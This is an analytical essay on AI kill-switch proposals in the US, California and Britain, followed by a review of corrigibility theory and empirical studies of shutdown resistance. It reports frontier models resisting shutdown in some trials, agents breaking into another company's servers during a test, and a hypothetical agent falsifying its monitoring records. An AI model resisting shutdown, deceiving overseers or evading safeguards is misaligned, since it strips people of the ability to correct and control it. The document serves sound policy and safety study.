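Lieu, a California Democrat, and Moran, a Texas Republican, presented the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026 as a response to two events of that summer. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), cites the Hugging Face intrusion and the June shutdown of Anthropic's models, for which the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law". But the bill is date-stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. The drafters apparently finished this version before the public knew about the intrusion, which helps explain why the bill fits the incident poorly.

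### What companies would have to be able to do

Under the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules, acting through the director of its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. A company would have to follow them if it met three conditions:

- It operates an AI system whose development took more than $100 million of computing power, at US cloud prices.
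- It makes that technology available to third parties, for example through a hosted service.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

Companies that offer a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to require these companies to maintain the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use that pose a risk, and shut the technology down. The bill does not explain how shutting a model down differs from stopping its inference. A company that hosts its own models can probably do most of these things already, as Anthropic did in June. The bill would legally require companies to keep that ability as their systems grow more complicated.

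The sponsors also say the bill would "establish a graduated response framework", but the text only requires the department to consider mandating one, and the department could leave every measure out of its rules. The possible measures include slowing a model, cutting its computing power, disabling one of its capabilities, suspending it, and moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version.

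The bill also does not require companies to show in advance that their kill switches work. The department would publish standards for shutting models down, but they would be voluntary and due three months after the binding rule. The department would check compliance only after ordering a company to act. A company that has never practised stopping a large AI service may discover faults in its kill switch during an emergency.

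### The emergency order

The department could order a company to act once it had determined, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
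- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

*AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes this as a power over models that endanger human life or the economy. The bill's text is broader, because only the second kind of incident requires any harm. The fourth kind, read literally, could include a customer-service agent that pursues the wrong goal for a few minutes. An order has to be proportionate to the incident, so the department could not justify shutting down a whole model over such an error. But companies would have to report every covered incident within 15 days, and they could overwhelm the department with trivial reports unless its rules narrowed the definition.

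In another respect, the power is narrower than some supporters suggest. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill would let the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". But "credible risk" appears only in the graduated framework that the department might adopt. An emergency order requires an incident that has already happened. The department could issue one before anyone was hurt if, for example, a model had resisted shutdown, but not if tests only suggested that it might.

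A company that received an order would have to preserve the model weights and the records of the system's activity, tell users and operators how the order affected them, and confirm that it had complied. Despite the bill's name, the model would survive. Investigators may need the weights to find out what went wrong. The order would be like safing a weapon rather than destroying it, and the company could later restart the model.

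The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days. This is more protection than Anthropic had in June, when the Commerce Department's letter gave no timetable for an appeal. But the bill sets no end date for an order and no conditions for lifting it, so a company could restart only by persuading officials or a court.

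Fines could reach $2 million a day for general violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. A company at the $500 million threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its technology, so it would lose far more by defying an order than by obeying. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the larger fine would be just over a third of its daily revenue. Such a company might find it cheaper to defy the order, although the department could also ask the Attorney General to take it to court.

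An exception for technical defects could weaken the fines. A violation caused by a defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. If a kill switch failed during an emergency, the company could argue that the failure was such a defect. The exception is reasonable for a late report or a faulty log, but it makes little sense for a kill switch.

### Whether the bill would have covered the July incident

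OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a security test, and the bill does not count events in "red-teaming or other structured testing" as covered incidents. It defines red-teaming as structured testing that takes place in a controlled environment, simulates real conditions and uses an adversarial method to find flaws.

OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the whole episode was structured testing. The department could reply that the environment was no longer controlled once agents reached the internet, and that nobody had designed the test to include another company's servers. This is a good answer on red-teaming but a less certain one on "other structured testing", which the bill does not define or limit to controlled environments.

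The exclusion has a sensible purpose. Researchers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests, and a developer that had to report every instance would have a reason to test less. The drafters could avoid discouraging tests and still remove the doubt by excluding only behaviour whose effects stay inside the test environment.

It is also uncertain whether the bill covers the model mainly responsible, a prototype that OpenAI never offered to customers. OpenAI would almost certainly be covered because it sells access to other expensive models. The definition of covered technology depends only on the cost of computing, which suggests the company's duties extend to an expensive prototype. But the definition of a covered company refers to technology it makes available to others, which suggests a model used only internally is not covered. A developer that sold nothing would clearly be exempt, however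 dangerous its models were.

The revenue condition is similarly ambiguous. If each model counts as a separate technology, no model released in 2026 could have met the condition that year, because it would have earned nothing in 2025. The condition makes more sense if "technology" means a company's whole AI service. The department, which would have to update these definitions every year, could resolve both ambiguities, but a company could challenge a rule that departed too far from the text.

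Even on the broadest reading, the bill would probably have changed little in July. OpenAI was able to stop its tests once it understood the problem, but it needed to notice the problem weeks earlier, and the bill does not require companies to monitor their models.

The bill would probably not have given the department a legal basis for the June shutdown either, because neither the gap in Fable 5's filters nor the worry about foreign military users involved a model pursuing its own goal or causing deaths or major damage. The bill would not prevent the department from using export law again.

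Supporters also draw much of their evidence from tests. An article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website calls the OpenAI incident and three similar ones at Anthropic "warning shots". All four happened during security evaluations. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, supported the bill by citing models that tried to disable their own oversight "in controlled testing". Dangerous behaviour in tests is a good reason to want a kill switch both for the tests themselves and for models in public use, where customers' systems may be less closely watched.

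### California's plan

California's proposals would reach further into development. Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required frontier developers to build in shutdown capabilities, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Newsom revived the idea two years later, amid alarm over that summer's incidents (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

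California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to report on whether several changes to the law were feasible and likely to work. One was to require a kill switch for frontier models and have an independent organisation keep verifying that it worked. The order did not itself impose this requirement. Another change was to make companies report a wider range of loss-of-control incidents.

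Newsom appointed four outside experts to advise the agency. One of them, the former White House official Jason Goldman, said one of the hardest questions in AI safety governance is whether a model "can be reliably shut down", according to *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026).

The recommendations came out on 18 November. As summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they call for independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified procedures for shutting their models down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its successors without human input.

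Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days and demonstrate that they can shut their models down. The state could itself shut down a system that has gone wrong if the company refuses to contain it.

These proposals would deal better with an incident like July's because they cover testing and require proof that the switch works. The proof would depend on whether the people checking it are independent. Rif Saurous of the evaluation organisation METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies so that they keep getting work. The report therefore suggests that state officials might assign auditors to companies.

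None of this is law yet. California legislators can start introducing bills on 7 December, and Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after taking office in January.

### Other bills and the British refusal

Congress has at least two kill-switch proposals besides Lieu and Moran's: Senate bill S. 5417 and a House bill from Representative Tom Kean. Feldgoise and colleagues write that all three would require ways to interrupt an AI system quickly, but that only some of the current proposals would also let officials order a shutdown. Without that provision, a company might have a working switch and sole authority over when to use it.

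In *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, Hale (2026) reports that the British government, by contrast, rejected calls for a kill switch in September. The quotation in the title goes on to say that those superintelligences would come from the United States, which is a real difficulty for Britain. A British order could stop computers in Britain or block a foreign service there, but it could not stop the same model from running in an American data centre, whereas an order from Washington in June took Fable 5 away from British users. This is a strong argument against relying on a national switch alone, but a weaker argument against having one, since it could still stop a dangerous system running in Britain.

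| Proposal | Main idea | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies must be able to shut models down, and Homeland Security can order it | Not law; still in committee in mid-September |
| S. 5417 | Require AI kill switches | Proposed in the Senate, not law |
| Kean bill | Require AI kill switches | Proposed in the House, not law |
| California order of 18 September | Study a kill switch and other changes to state law | Recommendations published; legislation still to come |
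| United Kingdom | No kill switch | Government rejected the idea in September |

In August, Lieu was pushing for a vote before the end of the year, according to KTRH's *Does AI Need A Kill Switch?* (2026). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any of the three federal bills not passed by then will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Where a switch could act

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that the strongest AI systems run across many computers, so unplugging one machine would not stop them. It also quotes President Trump, who has suggested that stopping an AI would be simple: "We'll have a little gear. Boom." Stopping these systems would instead mean intervening at the levels that Feldgoise and colleagues describe, from chips to networks, each with its own owner.

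The right level of intervention depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the company that hosts it can withdraw access, block the criminal's internet address or the software that connects the model to its tools, or disconnect the chips involved. An escaped agent may need a broader response. Whoever gives the order also needs a way to verify that the intervention worked, because a model that shows no activity on one network may still be running.

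Feldgoise and colleagues compare these measures to the emergency systems in refineries and chemical plants, which halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. Refinery engineers can decide in advance what pressure is dangerous and install an instrument to measure it, but no instrument reliably measures whether an AI agent is pursuing the wrong goal. People may therefore have to argue about whether it is before they can agree to shut it down.

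At Brown University, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, arranged the possible responses in the United States as a ladder. Each step up is generally less precise and more costly than the one before:

| Step | Action | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the problem | Developer or company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching carefully enough |
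| 2 | Disconnect it from networks and cancel its credentials, voluntarily | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts or credentials that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on computers the developer does not control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
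| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect it | Network companies, internet exchanges and data centre operators | Many private companies must act, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the system uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

The AI Kill Switch Act deals mainly with the second and third steps. An emergency order would go to the company responsible for the AI system, so the department could not use the bill to command a separate data centre operator, network company or utility. If the developer could not stop the model, officials would need other legal powers to take the later steps.

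Colgan and colleagues conclude that if an AI had to be stopped tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut its electricity quickly. If private companies would not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go to court. Colgan and colleagues think current proposals focus too much on who should decide and too little on how to carry out the decision.

Cutting grid power might not shut an AI down, even with clear legal authority. In two recent events, data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Data centres are designed this way because their customers need them during a blackout. If a data centre serves a hospital, keeping it running is usually the harmless option, but the same backup equipment would also keep a dangerous model running.

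Officials may also be unable to disconnect a model because they do not know where it is running. Running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so the places where one could run are smaller, more numerous and harder to find than the places that could have trained it.

### When the steps fail together

Colgan and colleagues describe a fictional case in which cutting power might be useful. A medium-sized company licenses a closed model, adapts it for cybersecurity work and runs it in rented space at a data centre. The agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. The original developer has no control over the adapted agent or the computers it uses, and the company's own monitoring shows nothing unusual because its records are false.

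The AI Kill Switch Act might not help much in this case. The medium-sized company could earn well under $500 million from the technology, in which case the emergency order would not apply to it. The developer might be large enough to be covered, but it would have no way to shut the model down. The department's rules could perhaps require developers to keep a means of shutting down any model they license to others. The bill does not clearly require this, and customers may not want another company to have that power over their systems.

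This case also suggests that six steps may not provide six independent chances to stop a system. The paper gives four reasons why the earlier steps might fail: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the system has turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or people cannot agree quickly enough that they have lost control. A capable system could cause several of these failures at once by deceiving the people in charge.

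At Goldsboro, a single accident defeated several safeguards, but an AI system that resists shutdown might deliberately look for a weakness its safeguards share. Adding another step that relies on the same people and monitoring would therefore add little protection. A switch controlled by a different organisation, with its own information about what the system is doing, would add more.

California's plan seems to focus on the first of the four failures, since the state would step in when a company refuses to act. That failure is the easiest for a government to fix, because it can threaten an unwilling company with fines or prison, as it did in June. Threats do not help when a company has lost control of its system.

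Many incidents would be simpler than these cases. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a local switch is "probably technically trivial". Where a company controls the servers, someone can cut their power or unplug a cable. Vermeer thinks such measures could have been enough for the incidents seen so far, but that stopping a system across the world would be almost impossible. Practical rules should therefore focus on detecting a problem while it is still confined to a few known computers.

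Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at Berkeley, suggested a stronger design to Hall. Each data-centre chip would stop working unless it received a regular signal, perhaps every minute. Similarly, American bombers turned back unless they received a valid order to continue. The chip design would be fail-safe against a dangerous model because officials would not have to reach every chip during an emergency. But a fault in the signalling system could shut down many harmless services.

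### Who decides, what stops and when

Klaassen and Frazier wrote in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (published on the legal website Lawfare, October 2026) that lawmakers had left it "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. Rozenshtein had made a related criticism of the June order. According to *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), he argued that the United States had enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for deciding when to use it.

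The AI Kill Switch Act answers the first of Klaassen and Frazier's questions fairly well. The Secretary of Homeland Security would decide but would have to consult two other officials, and Congress would receive a report. The sponsors present this as one of the bill's main benefits, because it would give the government "clear authority and process" where it now has to adapt laws written for other purposes.

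But consultation takes time, and the bill sets no deadline for it. Between Lutnick's letter and the June shutdown, agents working at the average rate of the July intrusion would have taken more than 700 actions. An official in Washington could usefully decide whether to keep a model offline for a week, but someone at the company, or an automatic system, would have to stop an attack in its first hour.

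The bill is less precise about what an order would shut down. An order could cover anything from one account to an entire model, and the department would have to choose an action proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident. That flexibility is sensible, since nobody can list every possible emergency in advance. But a user cannot tell from the bill whether everyone would lose access because of an incident involving one customer's agent.

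The bill is weakest on when a shutdown is justified. Three of its four kinds of incident have no minimum level of harm, and it sets no standard of proof. Officials may have to decide within hours whether a model concealed something or made a mistake, probably using information from the company whose model they may shut down. An agreed severity scale, like the one companies began drafting for jailbreaks, would help too.

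Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that a kill switch is a collection of ways to stop, isolate or safely degrade a system, and that companies without the right policies have "no prayer" of making it work. In *Why calling for a 'kill switch' is the wrong way to think*, Wintermeier argues that the metaphor itself hides how models work and how they get out of control. Both criticisms are fair, but the sponsors can answer that their bill already lists several measures short of a full shutdown.

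### The harm of stopping

A week after the bill appeared, Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen made the more serious objection that the switch would itself be dangerous. Their Washington Examiner article, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), describes the fear of a rogue AI disabling air traffic control and attacking the electricity grid as good science fiction that makes for bad policy.

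"Doomsday" is an exaggeration for most shutdowns. In June, most of Anthropic's customers could fall back on an older model. But the danger would grow if hospitals or utilities came to depend on one model for work that staff could no longer do themselves. A shutdown order meant to stop an attack on a power company could then also disable the tools its engineers were using to restore power.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the alternatives. Suppose that a system has a chance *p* of causing harm *H* if it keeps running, and that stopping it will certainly cause harm *D*. Stopping it is better when:

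*pH* > *D*

If the harm an AI might do is 1,000 times as great as the harm of shutting it down, officials should shut it down when they think the chance of that harm is above one in 1,000. If hospitals and utilities have backups that reduce the harm of a shutdown by nine-tenths, the threshold falls to one in 10,000. Preparing backups is therefore part of building a kill switch, because it lets officials use the switch earlier and with less evidence.

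If officials always acted at a one-in-1,000 chance, nearly all their shutdowns would turn out to have been unnecessary. Each one could still have been the right decision, but the people who lost a service would see only a false alarm. After several false alarms, officials might wait for stronger evidence than the risk justifies. Narrow measures reduce the pressure to wait because suspending one account does much less harm than suspending a whole model.

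The sponsors' best reply to Bambauer and Nguyen is the bill's list of graduated measures, which includes moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version. When writing its rules, the department would also have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. These provisions address the right problem, but they apply to the rules written in advance. The bill requires an emergency order to be proportionate to the incident, but it doesn't explicitly require officials to weigh the harm to people who depend on the system, an omission that one added sentence could fix.

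Supporters also argue that reliable controls would help the industry. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," said Mark Beall, the president of The AI Policy Network, who expects developers with good controls to win customers and enter higher-stakes markets. A hospital choosing between two similar products might plausibly prefer the one with better controls. The sponsors also cite a poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down. The poll is evidence that people want such a switch, but not that this one would work.

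A company may also be reluctant to use a working switch. Vermeer told Hall that the incentives are "just not aligned", because a shutdown costs a company money and may help its competitors. The person who notices a problem at two in the morning may have incomplete evidence and no clear permission to stop a valuable service. OpenAI's new rules on who can stop a run deal with this more directly than anything in the AI Kill Switch Act.

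## Designing an AI that accepts being switched off

A company may be reluctant to switch off a model that earns it money, and in theory the model itself could have a reason to keep running, because a system that pursues a goal will usually achieve more of it by staying on. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of this point: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Little Boy had no goals, so nothing in it worked against the green plugs.

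This argument doesn't assume a survival instinct, because even a robot indifferent to its own existence would fetch coffee more reliably if nobody could turn it off. The same reasoning applies to changing the robot's goal, since it will fetch less coffee once its owner has reprogrammed it to make tea.

The kill-switch bills would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model. That ability is less useful if the model resists shutdown, so researchers have looked for designs that remove the incentive to resist.

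### Corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. At a minimum, such a system must:

- tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to change it or turn it off
- not manipulate or deceive its programmers
- tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them
- preserve people's ability to correct it, including in any new systems it builds.

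Soares and colleagues would rather build a system that never has an incentive to deceive or interfere than penalise it for doing so. They argue that a penalised system would still have a reason to mislead people, so it would search for ways that the penalty did not cover. They compare the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

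To study the problem in a simple form, they imagined a machine with a shutdown button and set five requirements:

1. The machine shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It does not try to stop anyone from pressing it.
3. It does not press the button itself or get others to press it.
4. Any new machines it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it does its normal job as well as it can.

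Meeting the second and third requirements together is harder than it looks. Suppose a machine's work is worth 100 points to it, shutting down on command is worth *c* points, and there is an even chance that someone will press the button. By giving up one point of its work, the machine can cut that chance to 10 per cent. Its expected scores are:

- leaving the button alone: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5*c*
- making a press less likely: 0.9 × 99 + 0.1*c*

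The machine gains by interfering if *c* is below about 98. If it could instead give up one point to raise the chance of a press to 90 per cent, it would gain by doing so if *c* were above about 100. Designers would have to set the reward within this narrow range, and the range shrinks as interference takes fewer points. Soares and colleagues prove the general result and warn that a machine with too high a reward for shutdown might deliberately cause harm so that its programmers press the button.

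A reward that starts out right may not stay right. If the machine wins a lottery, for example, it can suddenly achieve more by staying on. Soares and colleagues therefore examined a method called utility indifference, which keeps adjusting the reward so that the machine expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the button. After an action *a*, the adjustment is:

*f*(*a*) = (expected score for work if nobody presses) − (expected score for shutdown if someone does)

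Adding *f*(*a*) to the shutdown score makes the two cases equal. The machine still shuts down on command, and it no longer gives up any of its work just to change the chance of the button being pressed.

But the method fails the fourth requirement. If the machine writes software to control construction equipment, it will not spend even a second making that equipment obey shutdown commands, because the adjustment compensates the machine for any loss if someone presses the button.

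The method can also reward the machine for avoiding bad news. Suppose its work is worth 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the machine only watches the toss, its expected score is 5. If it first builds a device that presses the machine's button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The adjustment makes both cases worth 10, so the machine's expected score doubles although the coin is no more likely to land heads.

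Shutting down is also hard to define. A machine halfway through constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it suddenly stopped controlling its heavy equipment. If it first had to dismantle its work, parts of the machine might need to run for days. The Enola Gay's emergency-landing checklist dealt with a smaller version of this problem.

Soares and colleagues left even their simplified problem "wide-open". Eleven years later, Nayebi (2026) still used their five requirements to define corrigibility.

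### Giving the machine a reason to defer

At the University of California, Berkeley, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, found a reason for a machine to leave its switch alone. In their game, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action worth *U* to the human, which may be positive or negative, and has three choices:

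- **Act** without asking, which yields *U*.
- **Switch itself off**, which yields 0.
- **Defer** by telling the human its plan and waiting. The human either lets it go ahead, which yields *U*, or switches it off, which yields 0.

A human who judges perfectly allows the action only when *U* is positive. If E stands for the average over everything the robot thinks possible, then:

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

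The left side is the value of deferring to someone who knows whether the action is good. The right side is the most value the robot can expect by relying on its own guess. Deferring is never worse, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 0.6 chance of being worth +10 and a 0.4 chance of being worth −20. Its choices are worth:

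- act: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2
- switch itself off: 0
- defer to a perfect judge: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth:

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e* = 6 − 14*e*

This stays above 0 as long as *e* is below 3/7, or about 43 per cent. The robot should therefore defer even to a fairly poor judge.

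A robot that is certain the action is worth +10 has nothing to learn from the human. It gets 10 by acting and 10(1 − *e*) by deferring, so deferring is no better with a perfect judge and worse with anyone else. The same payoffs show how the case for deferring weakens as the robot grows more confident:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Human error rate at which deferring stops being the best choice |
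|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Any error at all |

At 60 per cent confidence, a robot that stops relying on the human switches itself off, but at 90 per cent or more it goes ahead without permission. A wrongly confident robot is therefore dangerous even if it is trying to help.

A robot is sometimes right to override a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer its passenger a big red off switch. Designers also can't make every robot as unsure as possible about what people want, because a robot with no idea is not much use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

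Their results also depend on the simple assumption that people make mistakes mainly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the game to any pattern of beliefs and errors, and calls the original assumptions typically unrealistic. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a further limit, that the robot can learn what the human wants only from the human's decision about the switch. With another source of information, it might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself.

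The approach also relies on people to judge well and act on their judgement. Conitzer doubts that we can count on either, since people may not understand an advanced system and may be tempted to keep enjoying its benefits. In June, officials and Anthropic disagreed about whether Fable 5 was dangerous enough to take offline. At least one side was wrong, even though neither claimed that the model had resisted being switched off.

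### Planning as if the switch did not exist

A machine might also leave its stop button alone if it ignored the button when planning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes a system that works out its best action in an imagined world, where pressing the button does nothing, and then takes the same action in the real world. The system therefore has no direct reason to protect itself from the button.

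Holtman uses this method to add three safety interlocks. (The word here covers any mechanism that stops a machine under stated conditions, so these interlocks also serve as kill switches.)

- **A stop button** lets people halt the system if it behaves unexpectedly.
- **A time limit** halts it after a fixed period, in case the people overseeing it can no longer act.
- **A capability limit** halts it if its estimated ability to achieve its goal rises too high.

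The capability limit is for a system that becomes powerful faster than people can react, whether through intelligence, money or other resources. The time limit works even if nobody is paying attention.

Holtman acknowledges that these interlocks can fail. The system might still have an indirect reason to control the button. For example, a plan that involved threatening people might work better if nobody could reach the button. The system could also damage an interlock while pursuing something else, by misjudging what an action would do, or through random experimentation.

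The interlocks are not fully independent either. The system uses the same learned model of the world to choose its actions and to estimate its own capability. If that model is wrong, the system could choose a dangerous action that the capability limit fails to detect. The stop button and the time limit would still be available, which is a good reason to have all three interlocks.

Holtman concludes that no single safeguard removes all risk, and recommends several redundant safeguards and layers of human oversight. Policymakers would then have to decide how much remaining risk to accept, as Walske did for nuclear weapons.

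### Making shutdown the goal

Conitzer proposes building an AI whose main goal is to shut itself down. The system would do useful work only because it could not reach its off switch. If it became dangerously capable, it could also reach the switch and would turn itself off. Conitzer calls this a shutdown safety valve, after the valves that open when pressure gets too high.

The system would run inside two barriers, with the switch between them. Designers would make the outer barrier as strong as they could and the inner one just weak enough that any worrying ability would let the system through. Like the weak link in a nuclear weapon, the inner barrier must fail first for the design to work.

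This design deliberately breaks the third of Soares and colleagues' requirements, that a machine should not seek its own shutdown. They worried that such a machine might do harm to get someone to press the button. Conitzer shares this worry, so the system needs a quick and harmless way to shut down, and a goal that favours using it.

Conitzer gives an informal proof that developers using this design would never create a dangerous system, provided that four assumptions hold:

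| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is enough to reach the switch | Designers overlook a dangerous ability |
| Developers test a system between those two levels before trying anything stronger | Ability jumps past the safe range in one step |
| That system shuts itself down immediately | Training gives it a different goal, or it delays to finish other work |
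| Developers then stop building stronger systems | They make the switch harder to reach and carry on |

If all four assumptions hold, some weaker system will shut itself down before anyone builds a dangerous one, and its developers will heed the warning. Conitzer calls the assumptions "rather strong" and presents the proof mainly to show what could go wrong.

The last assumption is that people would heed the warning if a system switched itself off. OpenAI staff gave reason to doubt this in July, when they restarted tests soon after agents had crashed an internal service. A system switching itself off would be a clearer warning than that crash, but a company in a hurry could still treat it as a fault to repair.

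Conitzer also raises two practical objections. The system might waste time trying to reach the switch, although designers could probably make it give up soon and return to its work. More seriously, people might come to depend on a system that worked for years and then found a way to turn itself off. Conitzer therefore recommends tests that a system either passes quickly or never passes. The proposal is meant to supplement other safety methods, not to replace them.

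### Whether today's models comply

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials of thirteen models. Some models resisted shutdown up to 97 per cent of the time, despite explicit instructions to allow it. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models that could verify a shutdown request. These models failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of trials, depending on the setting.

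The tests were different, so these results do not prove that models have improved. The best recent results are still reassuring. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to comply in no more than 0.3 per cent of trials in each of Biyani and colleagues' three settings.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributes earlier results from the group behind the first study to unclear instructions. The researchers explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro that shutting down mattered more than finishing its task, and it complied in all 1,000 trials. It also complied every time they told it a newer model would replace it. They do not claim that the same wording would work everywhere, and they do not rule out a mild preference for staying on.

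A critic replied beneath the article that a model can cause trouble without a survival drive, as long as it can work out that shutdown would interfere with its task. This fairly describes the original theory, which never assumed such a drive. Google DeepMind's experiment is good evidence that the tested models put a clear instruction above their task. It is weaker evidence about future models if training makes them more determined to finish their tasks.

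Anthropic tries to build acceptance of shutdown into a model's values. In Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training, it asks Claude not to undermine legitimate efforts to stop or retrain it. Claude may object openly, and it owes no such cooperation to someone who has stolen its weights. The company's reasoning compares four cases:

| | Claude accepts correction | Claude does not accept correction |
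|---|---|---|
| Good values | Little is lost | Things may go well, but by luck |
| Bad values | People can prevent a disaster | The result could be catastrophic |

Claude is supposed to value this kind of safety for its own sake, even if it rejects Anthropic's reasons for it, whereas the robot in the off-switch game defers only while it is unsure. Claude would then accept being switched off even when it is certain and wrong, which is the most dangerous row of the confidence table. But this works only if the training succeeds, and Anthropic admits that it may not. The company also accepts that it could restrict a trustworthy model in ways it would later regret.

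A model that accepts shutdown still needs a way to verify who is asking. When Biyani and colleagues gave models no way to verify requests, those that stopped most readily for genuine requests also tended to stop for forged ones. Fable 5 was hard to fool, but it failed to comply with 23 per cent of genuine requests in one setting. Giving it a way to verify requests cut that figure to zero. An off switch therefore has its own always/never requirement, which is that it should always work for an authorised person and never for an impostor.

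### From ideal agents to real models

The theory concerns ideal agents that score every outcome and choose the action with the highest expected score. Today's language models behave much less consistently. Their behaviour depends on their training, their instructions and the wording of each request, so we cannot use a theorem about ideal agents to predict how often a real model will resist being switched off.

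Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the theory needs further assumptions before it supports fears of catastrophe. A system may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and staying on might serve one goal while harming another. A catastrophe would also harm many goals. The coffee argument alone therefore doesn't show that a system would resist shutdown when its actions were about to cause a catastrophe.

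Thorstad also examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which states that, under six conditions, an agent that expects to do better by staying on will reliably try to prevent its shutdown. One condition is that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with its shutdown button, and not about the interference itself. Thorstad questions this condition with the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and would rather eat it, but drops it because it was asked to. A machine might likewise prefer to keep working only until someone tells it to stop.

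Thorstad is right that neither the theory nor the experiments show that a catastrophe is likely. Schlatter and colleagues set harmless tasks, and most of the resistance that remained after the instructions were made clearer came from a single model. The theory is more useful for predicting when models will resist being stopped, most obviously when their work is unfinished. Some of the models that Biyani and colleagues tested did not stop even after verifying a request, and the stated reason was unfinished work.

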